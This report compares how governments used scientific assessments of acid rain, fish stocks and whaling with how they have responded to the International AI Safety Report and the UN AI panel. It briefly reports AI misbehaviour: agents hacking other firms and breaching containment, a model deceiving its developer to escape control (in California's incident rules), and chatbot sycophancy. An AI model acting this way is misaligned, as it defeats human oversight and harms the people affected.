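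The sources of the pollution probably explain more. Most sulphur comes from large plants that burn coal or oil, and a regulator can require each one to change its fuel or clean its waste gases. But nitrogen oxides come from millions of vehicles, and ammonia comes mainly from farms. The nitrogen calculations were also more complicated, so governments may have trusted them somewhat less, but nobody seems to have measured this.

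### What Eastern European officials heard

In *European Politics with a Scientific Face*, VanDeveer (1998) studied countries on the edge of the regime, many of them formerly communist. They contributed less research on the effects of pollution than the leading countries did, and had weaker institutions for connecting assessments to policy. They also saw other political and economic problems as more urgent.

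Officials in these countries did pay attention to the assessments, but largely as a sign of what the most powerful European countries intended to do. When the powerful countries agreed on what to assess and why, officials elsewhere concluded that European policy was moving in that direction and that they should follow. VanDeveer later attributed the assessments' growing influence in the region to political change, which was mainly governments' wish to join the EU.

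Poland refused the 1985 protocol and signed the 1994 one. Its government may have come to see the new ceilings as fair because of RAINS, but Poland also applied to join the EU in 1994. An applicant had good reason to accept a limit that its future partners cared about, whether or not its ministers knew about critical loads.

### Fish quotas

Fisheries scientists have recommended limits for much longer. Clark and colleagues count as assessments both the committees that recommend catch quotas under fisheries treaties and the advice of the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea. Each year the Council estimates how much fleets can take from a stock without depleting it, and EU ministers then set a legal quota. From the late 1980s to the mid-2010s, the ministers set roughly seven in ten quotas above the advice, although the average excess shrank. A 2013 reform required them to bring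 fishing down to sustainable rates by 2020, but they have continued to exceed the advice for some stocks.

The ministers seldom needed to dispute the science. A lower quota costs their own fleets money immediately, while the benefit comes years later and goes partly to other countries' boats. The advice also gives only a total, which governments must divide among themselves. For years the countries that fish for mackerel in the north-east Atlantic agreed on a total in line with the Council's advice but not on the shares. Each announced its own quota, and the quotas added up to far more than the total. For 2026 the Council advised a cut of 70%, to about 174,000 tonnes, but Norway, Britain, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on a total of about 299,000 tonnes.

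Governments that set quotas above scientific advice can later come to follow it, as they did for Atlantic bluefin tuna. In 2006 scientists advised the international commission for Atlantic tunas to limit the eastern catch to about 15,000 tonnes. Its members chose 29,500 for the following year, and the scientists later estimated that boats had caught about 61,000. Enforcement at sea was so weak that even a quota equal to the advice might have achieved little. By 2010 the members faced a proposal to ban international trade in the fish. The proposal failed, but they cut the quota to 12,900 tonnes for 2011, in line with the advice, and tightened inspection.

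In 2022, after the stock had recovered, the commission adopted a formula that calculates the quota from measures of abundance. The first quota calculated this way was 40,570 tonnes a year, up from 36,000. The members accepted a calculated limit, but it let them catch more fish, so a better test will come when the formula requires a large cut.

### The whaling commission's formula

The whaling treaty of 1946 requires the International Whaling Commission to base its catch rules on scientific findings. In 1960 the commission recruited scientists from countries that did not hunt whales in the Antarctic, and promised to bring the catch there into line with their findings by July 1964. When the deadline came, the scientists advised a limit of 4,000 "blue whale units", in which one blue whale counted as two fin whales. The countries with Antarctic fleets refused and agreed among themselves on 8,000.

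Between the late 1940s and the 1970s, Soviet fleets secretly killed about 180,000 more whales than they reported. Russian scientists began to disclose this soon after Chayes and Chayes mistakenly cited full compliance with whaling quotas in 1993.

In 1982 the commission voted to set commercial catches at zero from 1986, while its Scientific Committee reassessed the stocks. The committee then developed the Revised Management Procedure, a formula that needs only past catches and estimates of abundance from surveys. It estimates how far whaling has reduced a population, and allows no catch if fewer than 54% of the original number remain. Above that level, the limit rises with abundance and falls when the surveys are uncertain or out of date. The scientists tested the procedure in hundred-year simulations of whale populations, including cases in which the catch records were wrong or the environment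 had deteriorated.

The committee unanimously recommended the procedure in 1993. The commission declined to adopt it at its Kyoto meeting that May, and the committee's chair, the British scientist Philip Hammond, resigned in protest at how little regard the commission had for its scientists' work. A year later the commission accepted the formula but decided not to use it until members had agreed on inspection and other rules. Those talks broke down in the 2000s, and the zero limit remains.

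The Soviet disclosures gave opponents of whaling a stronger practical reason to insist on inspection, but many also thought it wrong to kill whales at all. The procedure could show that a catch was safe, but not that it should be taken. Because the commission had asked for a formula whose aims included the highest continuing yield, a recommendation to adopt the procedure sounded like a recommendation to resume whaling. Once scientists seemed to be recommending catches as well as judging their safety, opponents had less reason to regard them as neutral. Whaling governments, by contrast, complained that the commission had asked for scientific advice and then ignored it.

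Countries that want to hunt whales use the formula, but the commission that paid for its development does not. Norway, which had formally objected to the ban, resumed commercial whaling in 1993 and calculates its own quotas with a version of the formula. Japan, which left the commission in 2019, also uses the formula.

### How far legitimacy explains the differences

The cases differ in several ways that could affect whether governments accept and keep a calculated limit.

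| | Cost of keeping the limit | Can others detect cheating? | Trust in the calculation | Conflict over values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur | Moderate, and low for some countries | Fairly easily, at large plants | High | Slight | Ceilings adopted and kept |
| Nitrogen oxides and ammonia | Higher, spread over vehicles and farms | Less easily | Probably high | Slight | Ceilings adopted, several broken |
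| Fish | High and immediate for fleets | With difficulty at sea | Fairly high | Mostly over shares | Quotas often above the advice |
| Whales | Small for most members | With difficulty before inspection improved | High | Deep | Formula accepted but unused |

Trust in the calculation varies much less than the outcomes do. Governments broke nitrogen limits that came from a model they had helped to review, and the whaling commission shelved a formula that its own scientists had unanimously supported. A legitimate assessment therefore does not by itself make governments adopt or comply with a calculated limit. Legitimacy may still be necessary when the calculation assigns unequal burdens, since country A in the example would probably not pay double on the basis of B's figures alone. These cases don't test that directly, because none involves a calculation that governments followed despite widely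 distrusting it.

The best evidence that legitimacy helped is that Britain, Poland, Ireland and Greece refused the equal cut of 1985 but signed the calculated ceilings of 1994. They may have considered the new method fairer, but Greece no longer had to cut anything, and British power companies were replacing coal with cheaper gas for commercial reasons. A calculation that takes costs into account usually requires smaller cuts from countries where cutting is most expensive. When those countries sign, it is very hard to tell whether they trusted the method or just liked the result.

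## How are the international AI reports written, and who accepts them?

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describe the evidence, recommend no policies and leave governments to decide what to do. Neither provides anything like the model that sulphur negotiators used to turn science into national limits. Most governments that have commented in public approve of how the experts work. The main exception is the United States, which voted against the UN panel's appointment and declined to back the 2026 Safety Report. It is much harder to tell which governments accept particular findings, because neither procedure includes a step for governments to accept them.

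### How the Safety Report is written

The governments at the Bletchley Park summit wanted a shared account of what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses, and Britain organised the work. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) thanks the British government for starting the process and says it was important to him that the government agreed to leave the writers completely independent.

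That report was an interim version that 75 experts wrote in six months. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before a summit in France, according to the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI*. Two shorter updates followed in October and November 2025, and the second full edition came out in February 2026, just before a summit in New Delhi.

The 2026 edition had more than thirty writers. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain, outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The writers decided which comments to act on. The panel gave only technical feedback. No government approved any part of the text, and Bengio has final responsibility for it.

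Britain's part is mainly administrative. Nine staff from its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the secretariat with five from Mila, the Quebec research institute where Bengio works. The British Crown owns the copyright. The report is therefore partly tied to one government, although that government has promised not to interfere with the content.

Nearly all the reports' writers work at institutions in North America or Europe. The clearest exception is Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing. Experts from Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda can comment on a draft through the advisory panel, but they don't write it. Developing countries complained about a similar imbalance in who wrote the early IPCC reports.

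The report's scope has also narrowed. The interim version had sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the "global AI divide" between countries. The 2026 edition focuses on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI, though it still covers jobs and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues narrowed it partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

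### What a nomination shows

A country does not endorse the report by nominating an adviser. According to the disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer, or any government that supported it.

The nominees also had different relationships with their governments. In 2024 China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the United States nominated Saif Khan, a Department of Commerce official, and Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group. A comment from a serving official probably reveals more about a government's position than one from a professor.

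Members of the advisory panel could put disagreements on record. In the interim report, the Irish nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, objected to the tone rather than to any particular finding. He worried that the language made humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's influence on policymakers. Ireland was still among the nominating countries in 2026.

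The United States is the only country on the 2024 list of nominators that is missing from the 2026 list. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition, but their government declined to back the report and did not publicly explain why. No government formally approves the text, so backing it seems to mean little more than agreeing to be listed as a supporter. Since that would have committed the United States to very little, the refusal was probably deliberate, but it could reflect an objection to the content, to the process or to international AI projects in general.

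### How the UN chose its panel

The UN panel has a more formal basis, since the General Assembly created it through resolution 79/325, adopted on 26 August 2025. The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss the panel's annual reports (Minkara, 2026). It limits both to non-military uses of AI.

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the forty seats. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, and Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a list to the Assembly. The members come from 37 countries, including eight in Africa. China, Germany and the United States have two members each.

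The Assembly voted on the whole list on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the 193 member states recorded no vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

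Governments voted on the panel's members before the panel had written anything. A vote in favour therefore shows that a government accepted the membership, or at least did not want to oppose it, but not that it would accept whatever the members found.

### A report in four months

The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. They described the process to the General Assembly in June (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members split into seven working groups, on subjects from AI science to child safety. Members could read other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, handled urgent decisions.

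At a meeting in Madrid in April, members worried that one person might hold up the report. They agreed that each member would read the final text and decide whether to sign off on it. Anyone who refused could have the disagreement stated at the end but could not block publication. Nobody refused to sign off on the final text.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the result as a "broad consensus" in which no member has to endorse every point. Ressa told governments to treat the findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. If she is right, the panel left out some of what worried its members most. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it did because the panel, unlike the IPCC, keeps its drafts confidential.

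The panel also had little time for outside review. Ressa said at the launch that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. The panel is due to consult other experts more widely before the first comprehensive report in 2027. Because the preliminary report had less outside scrutiny than the Safety Report, governments have somewhat less reason to find it credible, even if its authors are equally good.

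Faster reports are less out of date, but their findings still age quickly. The UN report cites an estimate that the length of software tasks leading AI systems can complete had been doubling every four to seven months. By November, METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

### How much say should governments have?

The resolution left many of the panel's procedures open because governments disagreed about their own role. Tony Oweke describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He was not a neutral observer, because he had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations. His bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger government role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any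 channel for government influence.

Both sides had reasonable concerns. A country with few AI researchers has little chance of influencing an independent panel informally, so a formal channel would be worth more to it than to Britain or France. But governments could use the same channel to delay or weaken findings they dislike.

The two sides could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution. Governments meeting in plenary decide the procedures of the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, but the AI panel's members largely had to work out their own. This worried some richer countries too. In February Britain's delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. In June Britain was still asking whether the panel would publish its methodology.

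Governments also disagreed about whether the panel should give advice. In June the developing countries' bloc asked what concrete recommendations the panel was considering on access to technology. China hoped for practical, actionable recommendations. India, a member of the bloc, warned the panel against "policy prescription", and Switzerland said that drafting policy recommendations was not the panel's role. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise its work. At the launch he said that people familiar with the wrangling over IPCC summaries had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart.

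So far, the richer countries have mostly got what they wanted. Developing countries have many seats on the panel, but their governments have no formal way to guide it and have not got the recommendations that several of them wanted.

The table compares the two bodies.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | General Assembly resolution, 2025 |
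| Writers | A team of more than thirty under one chair | Forty members with two elected co-chairs |
| Governments' role | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Appoint the members and question the co-chairs |
| Subject | Risks at the frontier of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN staff, led by its digital technology office |
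| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Full reports | January 2025 and February 2026 | First due in 2027 |

The two bodies are not fully independent. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. At least four other members of the UN panel have worked on the Safety Report, as a writer, a senior adviser or a member of its advisory panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2024. The UN report also cites the 2026 Safety Report, including for the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Governments should therefore give agreement between the two reports less weight than agreement between two independent ones.

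### Members who work for technology companies

Developing and richer countries agreed that the UN panel should be independent of large technology companies. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that four of the panel's forty members work mainly for large American technology companies, and that critics have accused some of these companies of suppressing research the companies disliked.

The panel's two American members are Vipin Kumar, a professor at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor from the University of Colorado, according to an Associated Press report on the vote (Newsday, 2026). The four company employees are therefore listed under other countries. A government that checks only nationalities would miss that American companies employ four of the panel's members.

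In June the European Union asked how the panel handles conflicts of interest, given its members' links to technology companies, AI laboratories and national research institutes. Ressa answered that members continually disclose their interests and tell each other about any concerns over undue influence, and that the panel restricts access to its meetings and documents. Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other outside source.

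These rules may well work, but they mostly let the panel's members check one another. The ozone treaty's technology panel can exclude a member with a conflict of interest, but Ressa did not mention any such power for this panel.

There is also a case for including people from the industry, because private companies own the most capable AI systems and outsiders see only part of what those companies know. The ozone technology panel relied on industry engineers for much the same reason, but at first it excluded producers of ozone-depleting chemicals. The AI panel has included employees of large technology companies from the start.

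The preliminary report warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could undermine democratic accountability, and that governance tools are too concentrated at the corporate level. Technology companies have little reason to want either statement in a UN report, so the panel does not look captured. But four members could not have vetoed the statements, so the fact that none of them recorded a dissent is only weak evidence of how candid they were. Readers also cannot tell whether the panel dropped or softened any findings.

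### The definition of AI

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticises the preliminary report for defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who make it. Its definition describes AI systems as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor design. Salvaggio compares this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped the words "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also omits them but still describes a system designed to operate with some autonomy.

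Salvaggio thinks this wording draws policymakers' attention away from the choices companies make. For example, the report describes chatbots as having developed sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. He replies that training methods strengthened the tendency and that executives chose to release the products anyway. He also contrasts the report with IPCC reports, which repeatedly attribute global warming to human activity.

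He is right about the definition but overstates how far the problem extends through the report. As he acknowledges, the report's discussion of information and democracy also names design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm. Elsewhere, the report discusses systems that companies optimise for engagement, and it identifies the countries whose companies develop nearly all the leading models. A regulator who reads those passages could easily work out whom to regulate. The definition could do more damage if a country with few experts of its own copied it into a law without the rest of the report.

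Salvaggio attributes the definition's wording partly to Bengio's concern about AI systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect. That is possible, but forty people worked on the text, and Salvaggio offers no evidence about who wrote the definition.

### What each audience has shown

Governments made their statements in February and June 2026, before the UN panel had published anything. The statements are therefore better evidence of whether governments consider the panel relevant and fair than of whether they believe its findings.

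The United States considers AI important. Its delegate told the General Assembly in February that technologies of this kind would determine economic and strategic competition in this century. But an international report on AI may still not be salient to the US government, which can get much of its information at home because many of the leading developers are American.

In February, the United States challenged the legitimacy of the UN panel. Its delegate criticised the "non-transparent" selection of members, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The objection came months before the panel had any findings to dislike, which makes it more likely to be sincere. The United States did not dispute any finding, so its statements do not bear on the credibility of either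 report.

Only the complaint about selection concerns the fairness of the assessment. The others are about whether the UN should have a role in governing AI, so giving American scientists more seats would probably not resolve them. Later events may have strengthened the American suspicion. The preliminary report describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuing talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. The report makes no recommendations, but when Guterres introduced it in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he told governments "Do not wait" and warned about the lack of shared rules.

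The same objections do not necessarily explain why the United States refused to back the Safety Report, which is not a UN project. The United States had an official on the report's advisory panel in 2024, under a different president, and commented on drafts of the 2026 edition. This suggests that the report was at least somewhat salient to some American officials. The government's view of the report's credibility and legitimacy is unknown.

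**China** has taken part in both projects and voted to appoint the UN panel. It seems to consider the panel legitimate, and told the Assembly in June that it supported the panel's independence and objectivity. It has an interest in saying so, because it wants the UN to lead on AI governance.

How relevant China finds the panel appears to depend on what the panel studies. China asked it to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", and to encourage developers to share their technology openly. The panel's preliminary report covers both subjects at length. But China's vote and statements do not show whether it finds the report's warnings credible, such as the warning that nobody has a reliable method of controlling highly autonomous AI systems. For the Safety Report, the only evidence is that China keeps nominating an expert, which suggests that it finds the project worth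 following and the process acceptable enough to join.

The European Union gave the clearest evidence of salience. In June it proposed nine subjects, including cybersecurity, children and the labour market, for the short thematic briefs that the panel can issue between annual reports. It would be unlikely to suggest subjects to a panel it thought irrelevant.

The EU also told the panel it had the EU's support, with conditions. Speaking for the EU and several other countries in February, Cyprus said scientific excellence and independence would be essential to the panel's legitimacy. The EU's later questions about company ties, outside experts and the handling of disagreements suggest it had not yet decided whether the panel met that standard. The EU has nominated an adviser to the Safety Report since 2024, which again shows that it is willing to take part but is little evidence that it finds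 the report credible.

**Developing countries** want to know how AI could help them as well as what could go wrong. Morocco asked the panel to explain what AI does for development, and India asked it to give equal attention to opportunities. For this reason, the UN panel is probably more salient to them than the Safety Report. It reports, for example, that developers optimise current models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language millions of people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis". Ressa said members from the developing world had pressed for attention to opportunities, so wider membership seems to have affected what the panel wrote about.

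Many of these governments cannot judge the reports' credibility directly. Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. These governments have to rely on signs such as who wrote the reports. Indonesia raised the further problem that little research on AI comes from developing countries. A diverse membership cannot solve this, because the panel's job is to synthesise existing research.

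Developing countries have commented mostly favourably on the panel's legitimacy. Their bloc regretted that the United States had called for a vote in February. In June Uruguay's delegate, speaking only for Uruguay, praised the panel as impartial. Such praise may be partly diplomatic, and several countries made clear that they expected the panel to reflect their needs. If the 2027 report disappoints them, the argument over a formal role for governments could easily return.

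The Safety Report has one notable supporter among developing countries, India, whose minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition. A British minister also wrote one. Writing a foreword is closer to a public endorsement than nominating an adviser is, but Vaishnaw mostly praised the report's purpose and practical value, and called for fair access to computing power and data. India was also about to host the summit where Britain planned to showcase the report, so it had a diplomatic reason to welcome it.

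**AI developers** have left the least evidence of whether they accept the reports. Eighteen companies reviewed the 2026 Safety Report, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They evidently thought it worth some staff time, if only to catch statements that might hurt them. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the list. Reviewing a draft does not show that a company believes the final report or considers the process fair, and the writers were free to ignore its comments.

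The UN panel's four members from technology companies serve as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers. At the launch, a Canadian journalist asked whether technology companies and governments seemed willing to work with the panel or even listen to it. In reply, Ressa talked about giving governments and citizens the facts and Bengio mentioned a speech by Canada's prime minister, but neither named a company.

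## Have the AI reports changed what states and firms agree to do?

As far as public documents show, the AI reports have changed very little about what states and firms agree to do. None of the three large international AI meetings since the first full Safety Report produced an obligation that cites either that report or the UN panel's. No company seems to have publicly credited either report for a new commitment. A 2025 California law is the most likely case of influence, but the Safety Report's ideas reached it mostly through other sources.

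The clearest evidence of influence would be a rule that cites a report as a reason for what it requires. It would also be evidence if a state or firm changed its position soon after a report came out, as DuPont did in 1988, or agreed to something it had refused, provided that nothing else explains the change better. Vocabulary shared by a law and a report is much weaker evidence, because the people who draft laws and the people who write assessments read the same research, and in AI they are often the same people.

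### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

The first full Safety Report was ready in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, but the statement that the AI Action Summit (2025) issued there does not mention it. The statement commends the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul but only notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". It also reaffirms a commitment to start the UN panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the General Assembly created that August. Governments thus kept a promise to commission an assessment, but they had not promised to act on its findings.

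A year later, the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi mentioned neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel, and the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in it. Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", it recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and it repeatedly describes initiatives as voluntary. Yet India, the host, had publicly supported the report. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* describes ministers taking part in a panel discussion of the newly released report's findings.

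The United States and Britain did not sign in Paris, but both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The second text asked for less and dropped the UN panel, which the United States had voted against a week earlier. These changes are enough to explain why the two countries endorsed it, whether or not the Safety Report influenced them.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that it is a forum for discussion, so it could not have created binding rules. Its outcome was a summary by the two co-chairs, published in September. *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's digital technology office (ODET), lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

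| Text | Safety Report | UN panel | New obligations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Promises to start it | None on AI risk |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None |
| Geneva areas of agreement, July 2026 | Not mentioned | Its report is not cited | None |

One phrase in the Geneva list does resemble a finding from the UN panel's report, published five days before the meeting. The co-chairs reported agreement that countries must build "capacity, not access alone". The report had argued that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how the technology develops, as well as from unequal access to it. Governments may have accepted this finding, which would be the first of the four links between a finding and a lasting change in conduct. The example is weak, because developing countries had been asking for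 capacity long before the panel existed. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

Findings about danger had less influence. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, found that states said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a threat to peace or security. Their recurring theme was access to the technology.

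Tanner and colleagues give a somewhat more hopeful account, based on a closed meeting about AI policy later that July. Some participants thought the UN panel had given the UN a way to talk about safety and security as well as capacity. Others found the Geneva discussion abstract. A government delegation that received the report five days before Geneva had little time to change its instructions, so that meeting was a weak test of the report's influence. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, should be a better test.

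### Do the laws cite the reports?

California is the only plausible case of the AI reports changing a government's position. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. He asked a group of academics for advice instead. Their report came out in June 2025 and cites the International AI Safety Report. That September, Newsom signed a different bill, SB 53.

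SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers of frontier models must also report four kinds of serious incident to the state: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), death or injury from loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception that lets a model escape its developer's controls and makes a catastrophe more likely. According to Tanner and colleagues, these reporting rules draw on both the state's report and the international one.

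The connection is plausible because Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, two of the main writers of the California report, also helped write the 2026 Safety Report. But the law's opening findings credit the state's own working group, and its four kinds of incident do not follow the Safety Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. SB 53 was also easier to sign than SB 1047 because it mainly requires disclosure. The Safety Report may have helped persuade Newsom that some law was justified, but he would probably have signed a milder bill anyway. If the report did help, this is an example of the second link, the acceptance of an obligation based on a finding. Here, a state government imposed a legal obligation on firms.

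New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Tanner and colleagues mention New York only for coordinating with California on what counts as an AI incident. Any influence the Safety Report had on the act would therefore have come through at least one other document.

Neither report can have led to the EU's AI Act, because the European Parliament approved the act in March 2024, two months before even the interim Safety Report appeared. In July 2025 the act was supplemented by explanatory guidance, a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which most of the large American developers signed. Under the code, developers must assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Safety Report also covers all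 four. Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so his report's ideas could have entered it without being cited. But other drafters knew the same research and might well have chosen the same four risks if the report had never been written.

The reports' influence on China is harder to judge. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe said the Safety Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law, but they spoke anonymously and the published account names no law. The Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is guidance and not law, divides risks in a similar way. Its first edition, in September 2024, separated risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use. The second, a year later, added wider risks that follow from use. However, this is also a natural way to sort the dangers of almost any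 technology.

The Safety Report has a clearer link, through one of its writers, to a voluntary risk management framework for frontier AI. The writer came from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that worked on the framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2025. Participants in the July meeting disagreed about what would make Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risks seriously, but none is recorded as suggesting another report. Some thought policymakers would wait for evidence of human-level AI, while others thought that recent American actions and new models had already begun to change their minds.

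### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has a separate scientific panel, created by Article 68 of the AI Act, whose judgement can trigger legal action against a company. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The panel's strongest tool is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a particular model.

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect, even without proof, that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

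If outside researchers published evidence that a new model can escape a test environment, the process would run roughly as follows.

1. The panel gathers the facts. If it needs documents from the company, a third of its members can authorise a request, which would be 20 of the present 60. The AI Office decides whether to pass the request on.
2. The members vote on an alert, which needs a simple majority. The alert must give reasons and name a contact at the company.
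3. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.
4. If it acts, it can demand information, evaluate the model and ask the company to change something. The Commission can also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which brings further legal duties, such as reporting serious incidents.

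An alert can fail at the third step because Article 90 provides that the Commission "may" use its powers, which leaves it free to decline. Recital 163, in the Act's explanatory preamble, is worded more firmly and describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations". A preamble helps courts interpret a law but does not override its articles. Even so, an official who ignored a reasoned warning from a majority of sixty experts would have to justify that decision if the model later caused harm.

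Unlike the UN panel, the EU panel cannot include employees or contractors of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) says each member must publish a declaration of interests. At least 80% of members must come from the EU and a few associated countries. The panel is much more closely tied to a regulator than either international body, because the Commission appoints its members and the AI Office decides what happens to its requests. That probably makes its advice more salient to the regulator. An American company might see it as the regulator's own panel, but would still have to answer the AI Office's questions.

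Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's qualified alerts between August 2025 and August 2026, when the Act's rules for these models applied but most of its enforcement powers did not. The Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

The panel became busier in the autumn. Constantin (2026), drawing on a Euronews story, reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office had begun looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other firms. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, then contributed questions to the Office's requests for information. The questions covered every time a model had breached containment, whether this affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. The European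 Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from late November, describes this work and the panel's plans but mentions no qualified alert.

Scientists therefore helped decide what two companies must explain to a regulator. But incidents prompted the inquiry, not either of the international reports. Lawyers also dispute whether the Act covers this conduct. The companies' answers will be some evidence about compliance, but they will show how firms respond to a regulator that can fine them, regardless of what the firms think of its scientists.

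The Safety Report may still have had an indirect effect through the panel's members. They include Bengio, two writers of the 2026 edition, Maksym Andriushchenko and Charlotte Stix, and one of its senior advisers, Fredrik Heintz. Six more members, including the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reviewed that edition informally. These ten people know the report's evidence well and can use it when they draft a question or an alert, though they would know most of it even if there had been no report.

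### What twelve safety frameworks show

Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Many contain "if-then" commitments, such as a promise that if a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company will add certain safeguards before releasing the model. The commitments were voluntary when companies began making them.

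The Safety Report is unlikely to have caused companies to publish their frameworks, given the dates. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, before the interim report existed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit, and that deadline explains many of the frameworks that appeared in early 2025. The interim report came out only days before Seoul, when the companies must have largely settled what they would promise.

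New rules better explain the frameworks that appeared later in 2025. The EU's code calls for its signatories to have a framework, and SB 53 made one compulsory for large developers from January 2026. For example, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework in September 2025. The Safety Report covers manipulation, but the EU's code, which Google had signed a few weeks earlier, names it as a risk that developers must assess.

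On this subject, the Safety Report seems mostly to have described what companies were doing, and it may even have taken ideas from them. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw praises the report for highlighting if-then commitments, which companies had been making since 2023. Describing the practice to governments may have made it easier to turn into law, but that would have influenced lawmakers rather than the companies that already followed it.

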